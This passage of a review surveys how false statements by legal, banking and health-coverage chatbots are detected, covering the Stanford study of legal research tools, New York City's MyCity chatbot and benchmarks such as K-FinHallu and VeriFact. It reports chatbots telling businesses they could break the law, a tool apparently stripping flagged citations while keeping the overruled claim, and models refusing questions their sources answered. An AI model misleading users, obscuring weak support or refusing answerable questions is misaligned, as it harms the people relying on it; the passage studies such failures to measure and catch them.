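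**Is it still good law, and does it apply here?** Software can read the warning flags in citators, which are commercial databases that record how later decisions treated each case. It can also filter authorities by court, place and date. But a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, so someone has to decide whether the statement being checked relies on that point. A clean record can also mislead. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer cited a different case that had described *Casey* and still had a positive symbol in LexisNexis's own citator.

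Removing a flagged citation but keeping the statement it supports may make the error harder for a reader to catch. Westlaw's tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out those with a red flag. A checker that finds a flag should therefore withhold the statement along with the citation.

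*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each important claim by whether its authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. Checking most of these conditions requires a lawyer's judgment at some point, but software can reduce the lawyer's work by screening out answers that fail an automated lookup.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

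Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as some vendors' marketing suggested. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said hallucinations in Westlaw's tool were "nearly zero". The study appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, but the tests were run from March to May 2024.

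The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so they could not pick the ones the tools did badly on. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Seventy depended on a place or a date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the tools and scored the answers by hand. Another scorer independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original scores on 85.4% of them.

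An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition is broader than a check against the retrieved text, because an answer that faithfully cites a case from the wrong jurisdiction also counts as hallucinated. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column below excludes incomplete answers and is calculated from the rounded rates.

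| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters tool, was wrong nearly half the time when it gave a full answer. It searches only articles by the company's own lawyers and left most questions without a full answer, so its error rate across all questions was about the same as that of Lexis+ AI.

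The two tools' hallucinations also had different causes. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often when it had found useful documents but misread them. Checking the answer against those documents again might catch many of these errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and inapplicable authority to 38%. A groundedness check that reuses the same documents would miss many of those errors.

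Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only the company's Practical Law product. The company granted access after that version came out, and when tested, the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the others. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the tests and said it promised hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection". Magesh and colleagues reply that this promise doesn't require the citations to be relevant, since a tool could keep it by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

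A fairer objection is that the questions were harder than those lawyers usually ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in daily use, since only the vendors know what their customers ask. But hard questions are appropriate for testing whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, which was the purpose of the study.

### Newer tests

These rates are out of date because the vendors have since changed their products and underlying models. However, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still cite them, which suggests nobody has published a comparable test of the current Westlaw and Lexis tools.

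An October 2025 test by the evaluation company Vals AI had 200 questions on US law. Lawyers answered 71% accurately. Among three legal products, Alexi scored 80%, Counsel Stack 81% and Midpage 79%, and ChatGPT scored 80%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI's *VLAIR* defines an accurate answer as one that is substantively correct and has no incorrect elements, so about a fifth of the products' answers did not meet that standard. The products had trouble with questions that spanned several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

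The market leaders are missing from the results of the Vals legal AI research evaluation. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores make legal AI look better than it is.

*Commit or Abstain?* reports research in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and a database lookup would catch its invented cases anyway. Misread and outdated cases are the bigger concern for a deployer, and there is little evidence on how current tools handle them. In October 2026 a federal court was still reviewing filings whose author admitted copying propositions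 from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about the law are not lawyers and will not look up a case. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for such users in autumn 2023. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and was supposed to use more than 2,000 city web pages to answer business owners' questions.

In March 2024, journalists asked New York City's AI chatbot about basic duties of landlords and employers. The first five rows below come from The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a repost of that investigation, and the last comes from Offenhartz's *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024).

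| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
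| Can a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal rules |
| Can an employer fire someone for complaining about sexual harassment? | Yes | No |

The voucher answer matches federal law, so the chatbot may have repeated the general rule instead of the city's exception. In its false answer about tips, the chatbot cited a real source, the city's payroll and tip reporting information, according to Quartz. Many other answers had no links.

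Repeating the question would not have reliably exposed the voucher error. Ten of The Markup's staff asked the chatbot the same question and all got the wrong answer, though it had once given a reporter the right one. These eleven answers have a semantic entropy of 0.44 bits, well below the one-bit threshold in the earlier example.

The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that it was "wrong in some areas" and argued that technology improves by finding such problems in use. The city strengthened its disclaimer and warned users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

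The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, but its responses were still inconsistent. In the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked about business trash disposal and got a refusal, then repeated the question and got a detailed answer.

The city's technology office nevertheless claimed over 95% accuracy, which it calculated by dividing by the prompts it recorded. When the auditors divided by the questions users asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August, 50 were dissatisfied, so the auditors reported 71% negative feedback. The office put it at about 2% because it also counted everyone who gave no rating. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot misstated the law, which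 would require comparing a random sample of answers with the rules.

In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### Public services that published their testing

Alaska's court system took a narrower approach with its chatbot, AVA, which covers only probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property, and draws only on the court's own web pages. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that staff turned legal documents into vetted question-and-answer pairs. In testing, AVA still went outside its sources and advised users to seek help through the alumni network of an Alaska law school, although the state has no law school. The project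 was planned for three months but took well over a year, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). AVA launched in January 2026.

The team wrote 91 test questions, compared AVA's answers with the approved content, and corrected the system over several rounds. It then cut the list to 16 because people had to review every answer and the full test took too long. (Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026), which links to both lists, gives the number as 15.) A short list is useful for spotting sudden changes after a model update, but it cannot establish a low error rate. Even if the 16 questions were a random sample of what users ask and AVA answered them all correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 17%. If it answered all 91 correctly, the limit would be about 3%.

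People's Law School, a legal education charity in British Columbia, tested its chatbot, Beagle+, on 42 difficult questions from real users and published the questions, answers and ratings. Three lawyers graded the responses. They rated a response unsafe if it was wrong on a point that affected someone's rights or next steps, but tolerated a slightly wrong agency name. This standard suits policy checking better than counting all errors equally. *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) reports that 35 responses were safe with the first configuration, which used GPT-3.5, and 41 with the last, which used GPT-4 Turbo. The last configuration's other response was rated "very unsafe". The tests date from late 2023, and the lawyers had reused the same questions while improving the system, so new questions might have produced more errors.

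In the largest of these tests, run in the UK, more than 10,000 people put about 26,000 questions to GOV.UK Chat, which answers from official guidance on tax, benefits, visas and other services. Experts and automated tools rated the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. However, the score measures agreement with the guidance, not with the law behind it.

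People without legal training also leave out facts and start from mistaken ideas about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes models as likely to accept these mistaken premises and build on them. This was rare in the Stanford study, but the researchers wrote their false premises in precise legal language, and a worried tenant's question is harder to interpret. AVA and GOV.UK Chat can ask clarifying questions before answering. The Government Digital Service added this feature to GOV.UK Chat after finding that some users got no answer because of how they phrased their question. GOV.UK Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

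## Checking statements about financial products and rules

A bank usually writes the rules its chatbot explains, so the governing source is often easier to find than it is for legal questions. But financial answers contain many figures, and a wrong one is hard to spot from the wording alone. A check has to cover everything that could change what the customer pays or receives, along with any disclosure that supervisors require.

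| Part of the answer | What to compare | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Value, type of rate, product, date | Database lookup |
| Fee | Amount, trigger, how often it applies | Lookup, or calculation if it is a percentage |
| Limit | Number, unit, period, whether the limit itself is included | Lookup |
| Eligibility | Each condition against the customer's facts | Rule test |
| Deadline | Starting event, number of days, calendar or working days | Date calculation |
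| Required disclosure | Whether the approved wording appears | Text match |

Comparing a statement with its source text works poorly for amounts that depend on the customer. A product page gives the interest rate but not how much interest a particular customer will earn, so a strict comparison rejects the correct amount as well as wrong ones.

### Looking up and recalculating figures

Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026), in *FinRAG-12B*, describe a banking model from the software company Backbase. One of their prompts contains this sample source: "Our savings account offers 2.5% APY for balances over $5,000." APY, or annual percentage yield, is the return over a year with compounding already included. Suppose a customer with $6,000 asks what the account will earn in a year, and the draft answer is $151.73. The check has four steps:

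1. Extract the product, rate, type of rate, balance, period and result from the conversation and the draft.
2. Look up the current rate for that product. The database also gives 2.5% APY, so the rate is right.
3. Test eligibility. The customer qualifies because $6,000 is over $5,000. Someone with exactly $5,000 would not.
4. Recalculate the result: $6,000 × 0.025 = $150.

The interest figure in the draft is $1.73 too high because the model compounded the rate monthly: $6,000 × ((1 + 0.025/12)¹² − 1) = $151.73. An LLM judge could easily approve the draft, since the product, rate and balance are all correct.

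The sample source is also unclear about whether the 2.5% applies to the whole balance or only to the part above $5,000. If it applies only to that part, that part earns $25, and the page gives no rate for the rest. Someone at the bank has to record which reading is right before code can calculate the answer.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) automates this kind of check for questions about company filings. The system sorts claims into six types. It matches stated figures exactly against table cells and recalculates derived figures with a library of 47 formulas, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding. The $151.73 would fail because it is 1.2% too high. The same allowance would be too loose for a stated rate, since 2.51% would be accepted as 2.5%.

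The system's detector still caught 71.4% of errors when the wrong value was within 5% of the right one, such as 2.4% instead of 2.5%. In a four-week trial, 24 analysts asked 1,847 questions and reported 27 errors that the system had missed. In 56% of these, the claim required a calculation and the search had not returned the figures needed. A bank that calculates from its own product database can request each figure by name instead of searching for it.

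A model can also use a calculator while writing the answer. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a calculator, a programming environment and web search for questions about company filings. Correct answers rose from 52.4% with retrieval alone to 94.7%. Formal accounting rules in the prompt contributed 4.3 points of the gain, so most of it came from the agent and its tools. No solver enforced the rules.

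Lookups depend on accurate data. In *FinReflectKG -- HalluBench*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested detectors that could use structured facts as well as text. Adding irrelevant or faulty facts reduced the correlation between the detectors' verdicts and the correct labels by 44% to 84% for most methods. Some figures also come from outside the bank. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, give an example in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* of a model that puts the central bank's policy rate at 4.25% when the latest official data show 5.00%.

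### The K-FinHallu benchmark

Many financial errors involve words rather than figures. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models detect both kinds. The researchers, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, built 808 test dialogues from documents published by Korea's financial supervisor and consumer agency. Half of the dialogues end in an error, and the rest end in a faithful answer.

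GPT-4o first played both customer and assistant in 202 conversations, which human annotators reviewed and corrected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then supplied the altered wording for the first three of five error types, changing as few words as possible:

- **Contradictory:** the answer conflicts with the documents or the earlier conversation. The model changed a number, swapped "credit loan" for "mortgage loan", or altered a word such as "only" or "minimum".
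- **Unverifiable:** the answer includes an invented detail or an unsupported opinion.
- **Irrelevant:** the answer addresses a different question, for example by giving a period when the customer asked about a method.
- **False acceptance:** the assistant answers without evidence. The researchers kept the original answer but replaced all the retrieved passages with similar ones that did not support it.
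- **False refusal:** the assistant declines to answer although the passages contain the evidence.

The table gives the results for each detector. The false alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the models also had to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones.

| Detector | Wrong approvals | False alarms | Justified refusals recognised | False refusals recognised |
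|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 11% | 54% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 8% | 60% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 11% | 35% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 35% | 65% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 6% | 60% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41% | 8% | 71% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 9% | 48% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 42% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 43% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 88% | 33% | 58% |
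| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 24% | 32% | 94% | 0% |
| Kanana 2 30B | 13% | 80% | 62% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate detector, missed about one error in six. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models missed fewer wrong numbers but were hardly better at catching swapped financial terms. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Errors that repeated a true fact from the same document were especially hard to catch. In one dialogue, the customer asked when monitoring of preparations for a new fund-valuation rule would begin, and the altered answer gave the date the rule took effect. GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant answers written by GPT-4o but only 41% of those written by Gemini. GPT-4o's answers tended to be plainly off topic, while Gemini's more often repeated true facts from the document. Because the date in such an answer may be correct, a lookup has to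 confirm that it comes from the field the customer asked about.

Nearly every model performed worst on refusals. A refusal contains no claim to compare with the retrieved passages, so a detector has to check whether any of them answers the question. GPT-5 tended to classify refusals as errors whether or not they were justified, while the two 70B Llama models never detected an unjustified refusal.

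Training helped when it taught the model to look for the evidence first. Qwen3-8B classified 75% of refusals correctly after training on 2,624 other dialogues, each with a short explanation of whether the passages contained the answer and whether the response was therefore right. After training on the labels alone, it classified 43% correctly.

### Errors in a deployed service

Cho and colleagues also report an internal field test of a RAG-based financial service already in use. They attribute it to an unnamed industry partner, so the figures may not describe KakaoBank's own service. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as errors, a category that also covered outdated documents, mishandled prompt attacks and answers that needed trimming. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The estimate for the whole service follows in three steps:

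- Hallucinations among the inspected answers: 224 ÷ 434 = 51.6%
- Expected hallucinations among all flagged answers: 960 × 0.516 ≈ 495
- Share of all answers: 495 ÷ 2,265 ≈ 21.9%

This estimate assumes that the 434 inspected answers were typical of all 960 flagged answers, but the researchers do not explain how they chose the 434. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the other 526 flagged answers were hallucinations, and 33.1% if all of them were. The estimate also assumes that the assessors missed no hallucinations among the 1,305 answers they did not flag.

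The 21.9% figure also doesn't measure the share of answers containing a false policy statement. It includes false refusals, which made up 11 of the 224 confirmed cases. It probably leaves out answers that faithfully repeated an outdated document, because the assessors had a separate category for those.

Of the 224 errors, 22 were classed as number errors, 73 as invented details and 65 as answers given without evidence. Exact number checks alone would probably have missed most of the errors in this service, although some invented details may have contained figures.

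### Errors that build up over a conversation

Another 11 of the 224 hallucinations contradicted something earlier in the conversation. A check that covers only the last answer and its sources cannot detect this. Suppose a chatbot first tells a customer that transfers are free and later correctly gives a $10 fee. The second answer will pass the check, but the customer has still received a false one. The system has to compare the two answers and tell the customer which was wrong.

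Facts about the customer can also come from earlier messages. Suppose the saver with $6,000 mentions a plan to withdraw $2,000 next week and later asks, "So what rate will I get?" The answer "2.5%" matches the product page, but the balance will soon be too low to qualify.

A model can also misread a short follow-up question when rewriting it for a search. Ryt Bank, a Malaysian bank whose customers can make payments by chat, has its model rewrite such questions before searching. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "How many can I save?" becomes "How many favorite transferees can I save?" (saved payment recipients). If the model picks the wrong subject, the search and the answer will both address the wrong question. The checker therefore needs the original conversation as well as the rewritten question.

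However, a checker should not treat the conversation as evidence of the bank's rules. K-FinHallu's definition of a faithful answer allows support from the dialogue history as well as the retrieved passages. That is safe in the benchmark because the earlier answers are correct. In a live chat, a checker using this definition could accept a false fee in the fifth answer because the second answer stated it. The benchmark does not test this because each faulty dialogue contains only one error.

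Testing whole conversations by hand is slow, so some developers use language models to play the customers. *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes simulated customers based on real transactions and conversations. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) uses similar simulated customers to test a bank's agent for sorting fraud, scam and dispute cases. The bank still has to check the answers in these conversations against its rules.

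### Long financial documents

Prospectuses and annual reports can run to hundreds of pages, and the sentence needed to check a statement may be anywhere in them. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem. It pairs questions about filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission with correct and hallucinated answers, then surrounds the relevant passage with up to 30,000 tokens of other filing text. Detection became less accurate as the documents grew longer.

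Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, found that the benchmark's hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and its correct ones 35.0, so a detector could score well by flagging long answers without reading the source. They therefore generated new errors of nine kinds. An LLM judge missed 5.3% of invented regulatory statements and 6.8% of wrong numbers, but 26.4% of unsupported inferences and 38.2% of reasoning errors.

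A revised prompt raised the judge's overall accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%, but flagging every answer as hallucinated would have scored about 89%, because that share of the test answers were hallucinated. The revised prompt also gave the judge the correct answer, which a live system does not have.

That may also explain why Chen, Zhu and Wang found no effect of document length, since a judge that already has the correct answer does not need to find the evidence. But all the detectors that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested on *TRIVIA+* did worse on long sources.

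### What banks publish about their own checks

Chua and colleagues, some of whom work for Ryt Bank or its AI developer, report hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the bank's production logs. The bank tolerates up to 0.5% in payments and other high-stakes tasks, and up to 2% in general questions. Before a payment goes through, software validates the details and the customer has to approve a summary, but neither step tests whether an answer about a fee is true.

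The 1.5% rate is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the number of cases or explain how the bank identified hallucinations. The rate appears to cover all uses of the system, but most of the hallucinations were in answers to general questions. If general questions made up a quarter of the cases and accounted for nearly all the errors, about 6% of the answers to them would be wrong, three times the bank's limit. The published prompt forbids information that is not in the bank's FAQ material, but it also allows guidance on general financial questions "based on common financial knowledge".

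Backbase reports that more than 40 financial institutions use its system, which the company trained to reply "I don't know" when the retrieved passages do not answer the question. The final model refused to answer 12.0% of 258 banking questions, compared with 20.2% for GPT-4.1. In a comparison of training methods, one version refused 13.2% of questions, but only 56% of those refusals were correct. In the rest, the passages contained the answer.

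At a large US credit union, the share of queries resolved without a human rose from 77.4% with the older model to 84.5% with the new one, based on 3,297 queries from 2025. This is useful evidence about workload, but some customers may not have asked for a human because they believed a false answer. Banks may soon face outside tests as well. According to *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026), the Korean institute plans to start formally evaluating financial companies' AI for hallucinations and other risks in 2027.

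## Checking statements about treatment and health coverage

Clinicians use "medical policy" to mean guidance on which treatment a patient should have, while insurers use it to mean their rules on what they will pay for. "You qualify for an insulin pump" could mean that a guideline recommends a pump or that the patient's plan will pay for one. A checker has to work out which claim the answer makes, or test both, because a different source governs each.

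| Statement about | Governing source | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | Clinical guideline | When the medical society issues a new edition |
| Dose and warnings | Drug label | Whenever the manufacturer or regulator revises it |
| Services the plan includes | Plan document | Usually each plan year |
| Approval for a particular patient | The insurer's medical policy and prior-authorisation criteria | Whenever the insurer revises them |
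| Coverage that plans must provide | Federal and state law | When lawmakers or regulators amend it |

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Statements about prior authorisation are harder to check than statements about the clinic itself. For example, one clinic's chatbot invented specialist titles, and checking them against a staff list would reveal the error.

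Guidelines on related subjects can be published years apart. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested models on four US guidelines about heart disease and diabetes, one from 2019, one from 2025 and two from 2026. The oldest, on preventing heart disease, may contain advice on blood pressure or cholesterol that the newer ones have replaced. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that keeps guidelines outside the model so that updates apply at once. In this system, medical experts choose the guideline for each case because the model chose poorly.

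Coverage rules also vary by state, insurer and type of insurance. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) gives the example of an appeal that would succeed under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, but fail under New York's Medicaid programme for people on low incomes. A chatbot can't answer such a question correctly without knowing the type of insurance. The insurer's decision is not always final either. In California, independent reviewers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, under state-regulated commercial plans. A chatbot that presents an insurer's refusal as final may therefore mislead a patient who would win an appeal.

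### Checking treatment advice against its sources

SourceCheckup, a method published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, uses an LLM judge to test whether the web pages a model cites support the medical statements in its answer. Zhang and colleagues report that at least half of the responses were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that working links did not guarantee support, even when the model used retrieval.

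A link to a long guideline also leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether 14 models could prove each claim with an exact quotation:

1. Each model received the same guideline sections and answered 222 questions, attaching a quotation to every claim.
2. Ordinary code checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting.
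3. An LLM judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, and decided whether they supported every point.

Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for eight of the models. For the last column, the judge searched the sections again for evidence missing from the model's quotes.

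| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotations | Claims fully supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
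| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5's quotations were accurate but left out some of the evidence its claims needed. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and purpose, not the starting week. The second search found the missing evidence for most such claims. Blocking every claim with an incomplete quotation would therefore raise many false alarms, most of which a deployer could avoid by searching again.

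These rates are for claims, whereas the SourceCheckup result is for whole responses. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer. If its unsupported claims were spread randomly across answers, its quotations would fully support only about half of its answers, or about five in six after the second search. The conditions were also favourable, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained an answer.

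Across all 14 models, 87% of the 3,145 inadequately supported claims added a detail that the quotation did not contain. In 293 cases the claim was stronger than the recommendation, for example "must" instead of "should". In 115 it widened the group of patients, for example by applying advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Zhang and colleagues call this "scope inflation". It was rare, but it can do more harm than a missing quotation because the advice may be wrong for the patient who reads it.

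Doctors and LLM judges also disagree about claims that require an inference. For *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians checked 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3%. Most disagreements resembled one in which a drug was "not recommended" for patients with an eGFR (a measure of kidney function) below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. GPT-5.5's stricter verdict is defensible, because a rule against using a drug below 30 does not establish that everyone above 30 can take the full dose. A checker needs the label's whole dosing section to decide whether the claim is supported.

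### Checking statements about a patient against the record

Treatment advice often depends on facts about the patient, which can't be checked against a guideline. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks text about a patient against that patient's electronic health record. The system splits both the text and the clinical notes into short statements. For each statement in the text, it retrieves up to 50 from the notes and gives them to an LLM judge, along with their dates and authors. The judge labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". In one summary, a model wrote that doctors had put a patient on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact marked this as not supported because the reason recorded in the notes was a procedure.

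The researchers tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by clinicians and some by a model. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label, or a later discussion, settled the correct verdict. For the summaries written by a model, the results were:

| Unit checked | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the settled label |
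|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. In their abstract, they compare its 92.7% agreement with 88.5% for clinicians, but the first figure is for sentences and the second for short claims. They also favoured VeriFact by comparing its verdicts with a label that combined several opinions, while comparing each clinician with other individuals, whose mistakes lower the agreement. VeriFact's figures are also the best from several settings tried on the same data. The results show that it performs about as well as a clinician on this task, which is still useful because the clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the labels.

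Clinicians disagreed most about the statements that a check is supposed to catch. Agreement was only 31% to 34% on statements that at least one clinician labeled "not supported", and 31% to 51% on those that at least one labeled "not addressed". These figures are low by design because they exclude statements that everyone approved, but they still show that clinicians were seldom unanimous about an error. A high overall agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how many false statements the system catches. VeriFact also tended to label statements "not supported" where the clinicians' label was "not addressed". This difference matters if the next step is to correct "not supported" statements but look for more information about "not addressed" ones.

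VeriFact treats the record as true, although records can contain misdiagnoses and old information that staff have copied forward. It also does not check for omissions. Splitting text into separate claims can create claims nobody made. For example, the model extracted from a list of tests and findings the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

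### Checking coverage answers against plan documents

There is less evidence on coverage answers. The largest test described here is in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026). The researchers, one of whom works for Optum AI, used 814 medical procedure codes and seven real plan documents, and compared each system's verdict of "covered" or "not covered" with 5,698 human decisions.

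Finding the right passage made the biggest difference. For an insulin pump, for example, an ordinary search would return the section on diabetes, but the rule is more likely to be under "durable medical equipment." About 20 certified coding specialists marked the passages that decide coverage in 172 other plan documents, and the researchers trained a search model on those labels.

| System | Text provided | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 codes |
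|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Whole plan document | 82% | $3,520 |
| GPT-4.1 | Retrieved passages | 92% | $880 |
| GPT-5 mini | Retrieved passages | 94% | $440 |
| o3 | Retrieved passages | 94% | $880 |
| Formal rules written by GPT-4.1 | Retrieved passages | 87% | $2 |

Even at 94% accuracy, about 340 of the 5,698 verdicts would be wrong. The accuracy figures also make the systems look better than they are, because those figures and the published F1 scores together imply that the right answer was the same, presumably "covered", in at least three quarters of cases. A system that always answered "covered" would then score at least 75%, not far below GPT-4.1 with the whole document. Pokharel and colleagues do not report how often each system approved a procedure that the plan excludes, which is the error most likely to leave a patient with a bill. Their test also contains no facts about patients,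 so it checks only whether a plan includes a procedure, not whether a particular person qualifies for it.

*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) did include such facts, but its first test had only nine questions about a simplified hospital policy. Five of the seven models answered seven questions correctly in all ten trials and missed the same two each time. One of the two was about an off-duty police officer whose son had bitten him. The policy excludes injuries that arise from police service, and the models wrongly applied the exclusion to anyone who is a police officer. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 88%, and all of these models are now old.

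Prior authorisation is harder still because it combines plan rules with clinical evidence. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 75 healthcare tasks in simulated software, with a handbook of 1,290 documents that included insurance policies and drug criteria. The best agent completed 28.0% of the tasks. The highest scores were 29.3% for preparing authorisation requests and 41.3% for reviewing them for the insurer. An agent had to complete every required step to pass a task, so these scores do not measure how accurate its coverage decisions were.

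The researchers attributed only 0.8% of 5,886 failed attempts to hallucination. They attributed 13.2% to breaches of policy, mostly misread criteria, and 35.4% to poor medical or procedural judgement, which included misapplying the right criteria. A check that looks only for invented rules would miss nearly all of these errors.

Medical knowledge does not include an insurer's criteria. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested models on writing requests to insurers from patients' histories, without the insurer's reasons for refusing such requests. The test left these reasons out because a clinic's software usually does not have them. The paper's subtitle summarises the result as "Strong Clinical Content, Weak Administrative Scaffolding".

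People also struggle with some of these questions. *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs* (Dugan, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 184 completed encounters between mystery shoppers and counsellors who advise people on Medicare. The counsellors were accurate 94.3% of the time on how traditional Medicare differs from Medicare Advantage, its privately run alternative, but only 26.1% of the time on whether a named clinician was in a plan's network. A chatbot could look that up in the insurer's directory, provided the directory is current.

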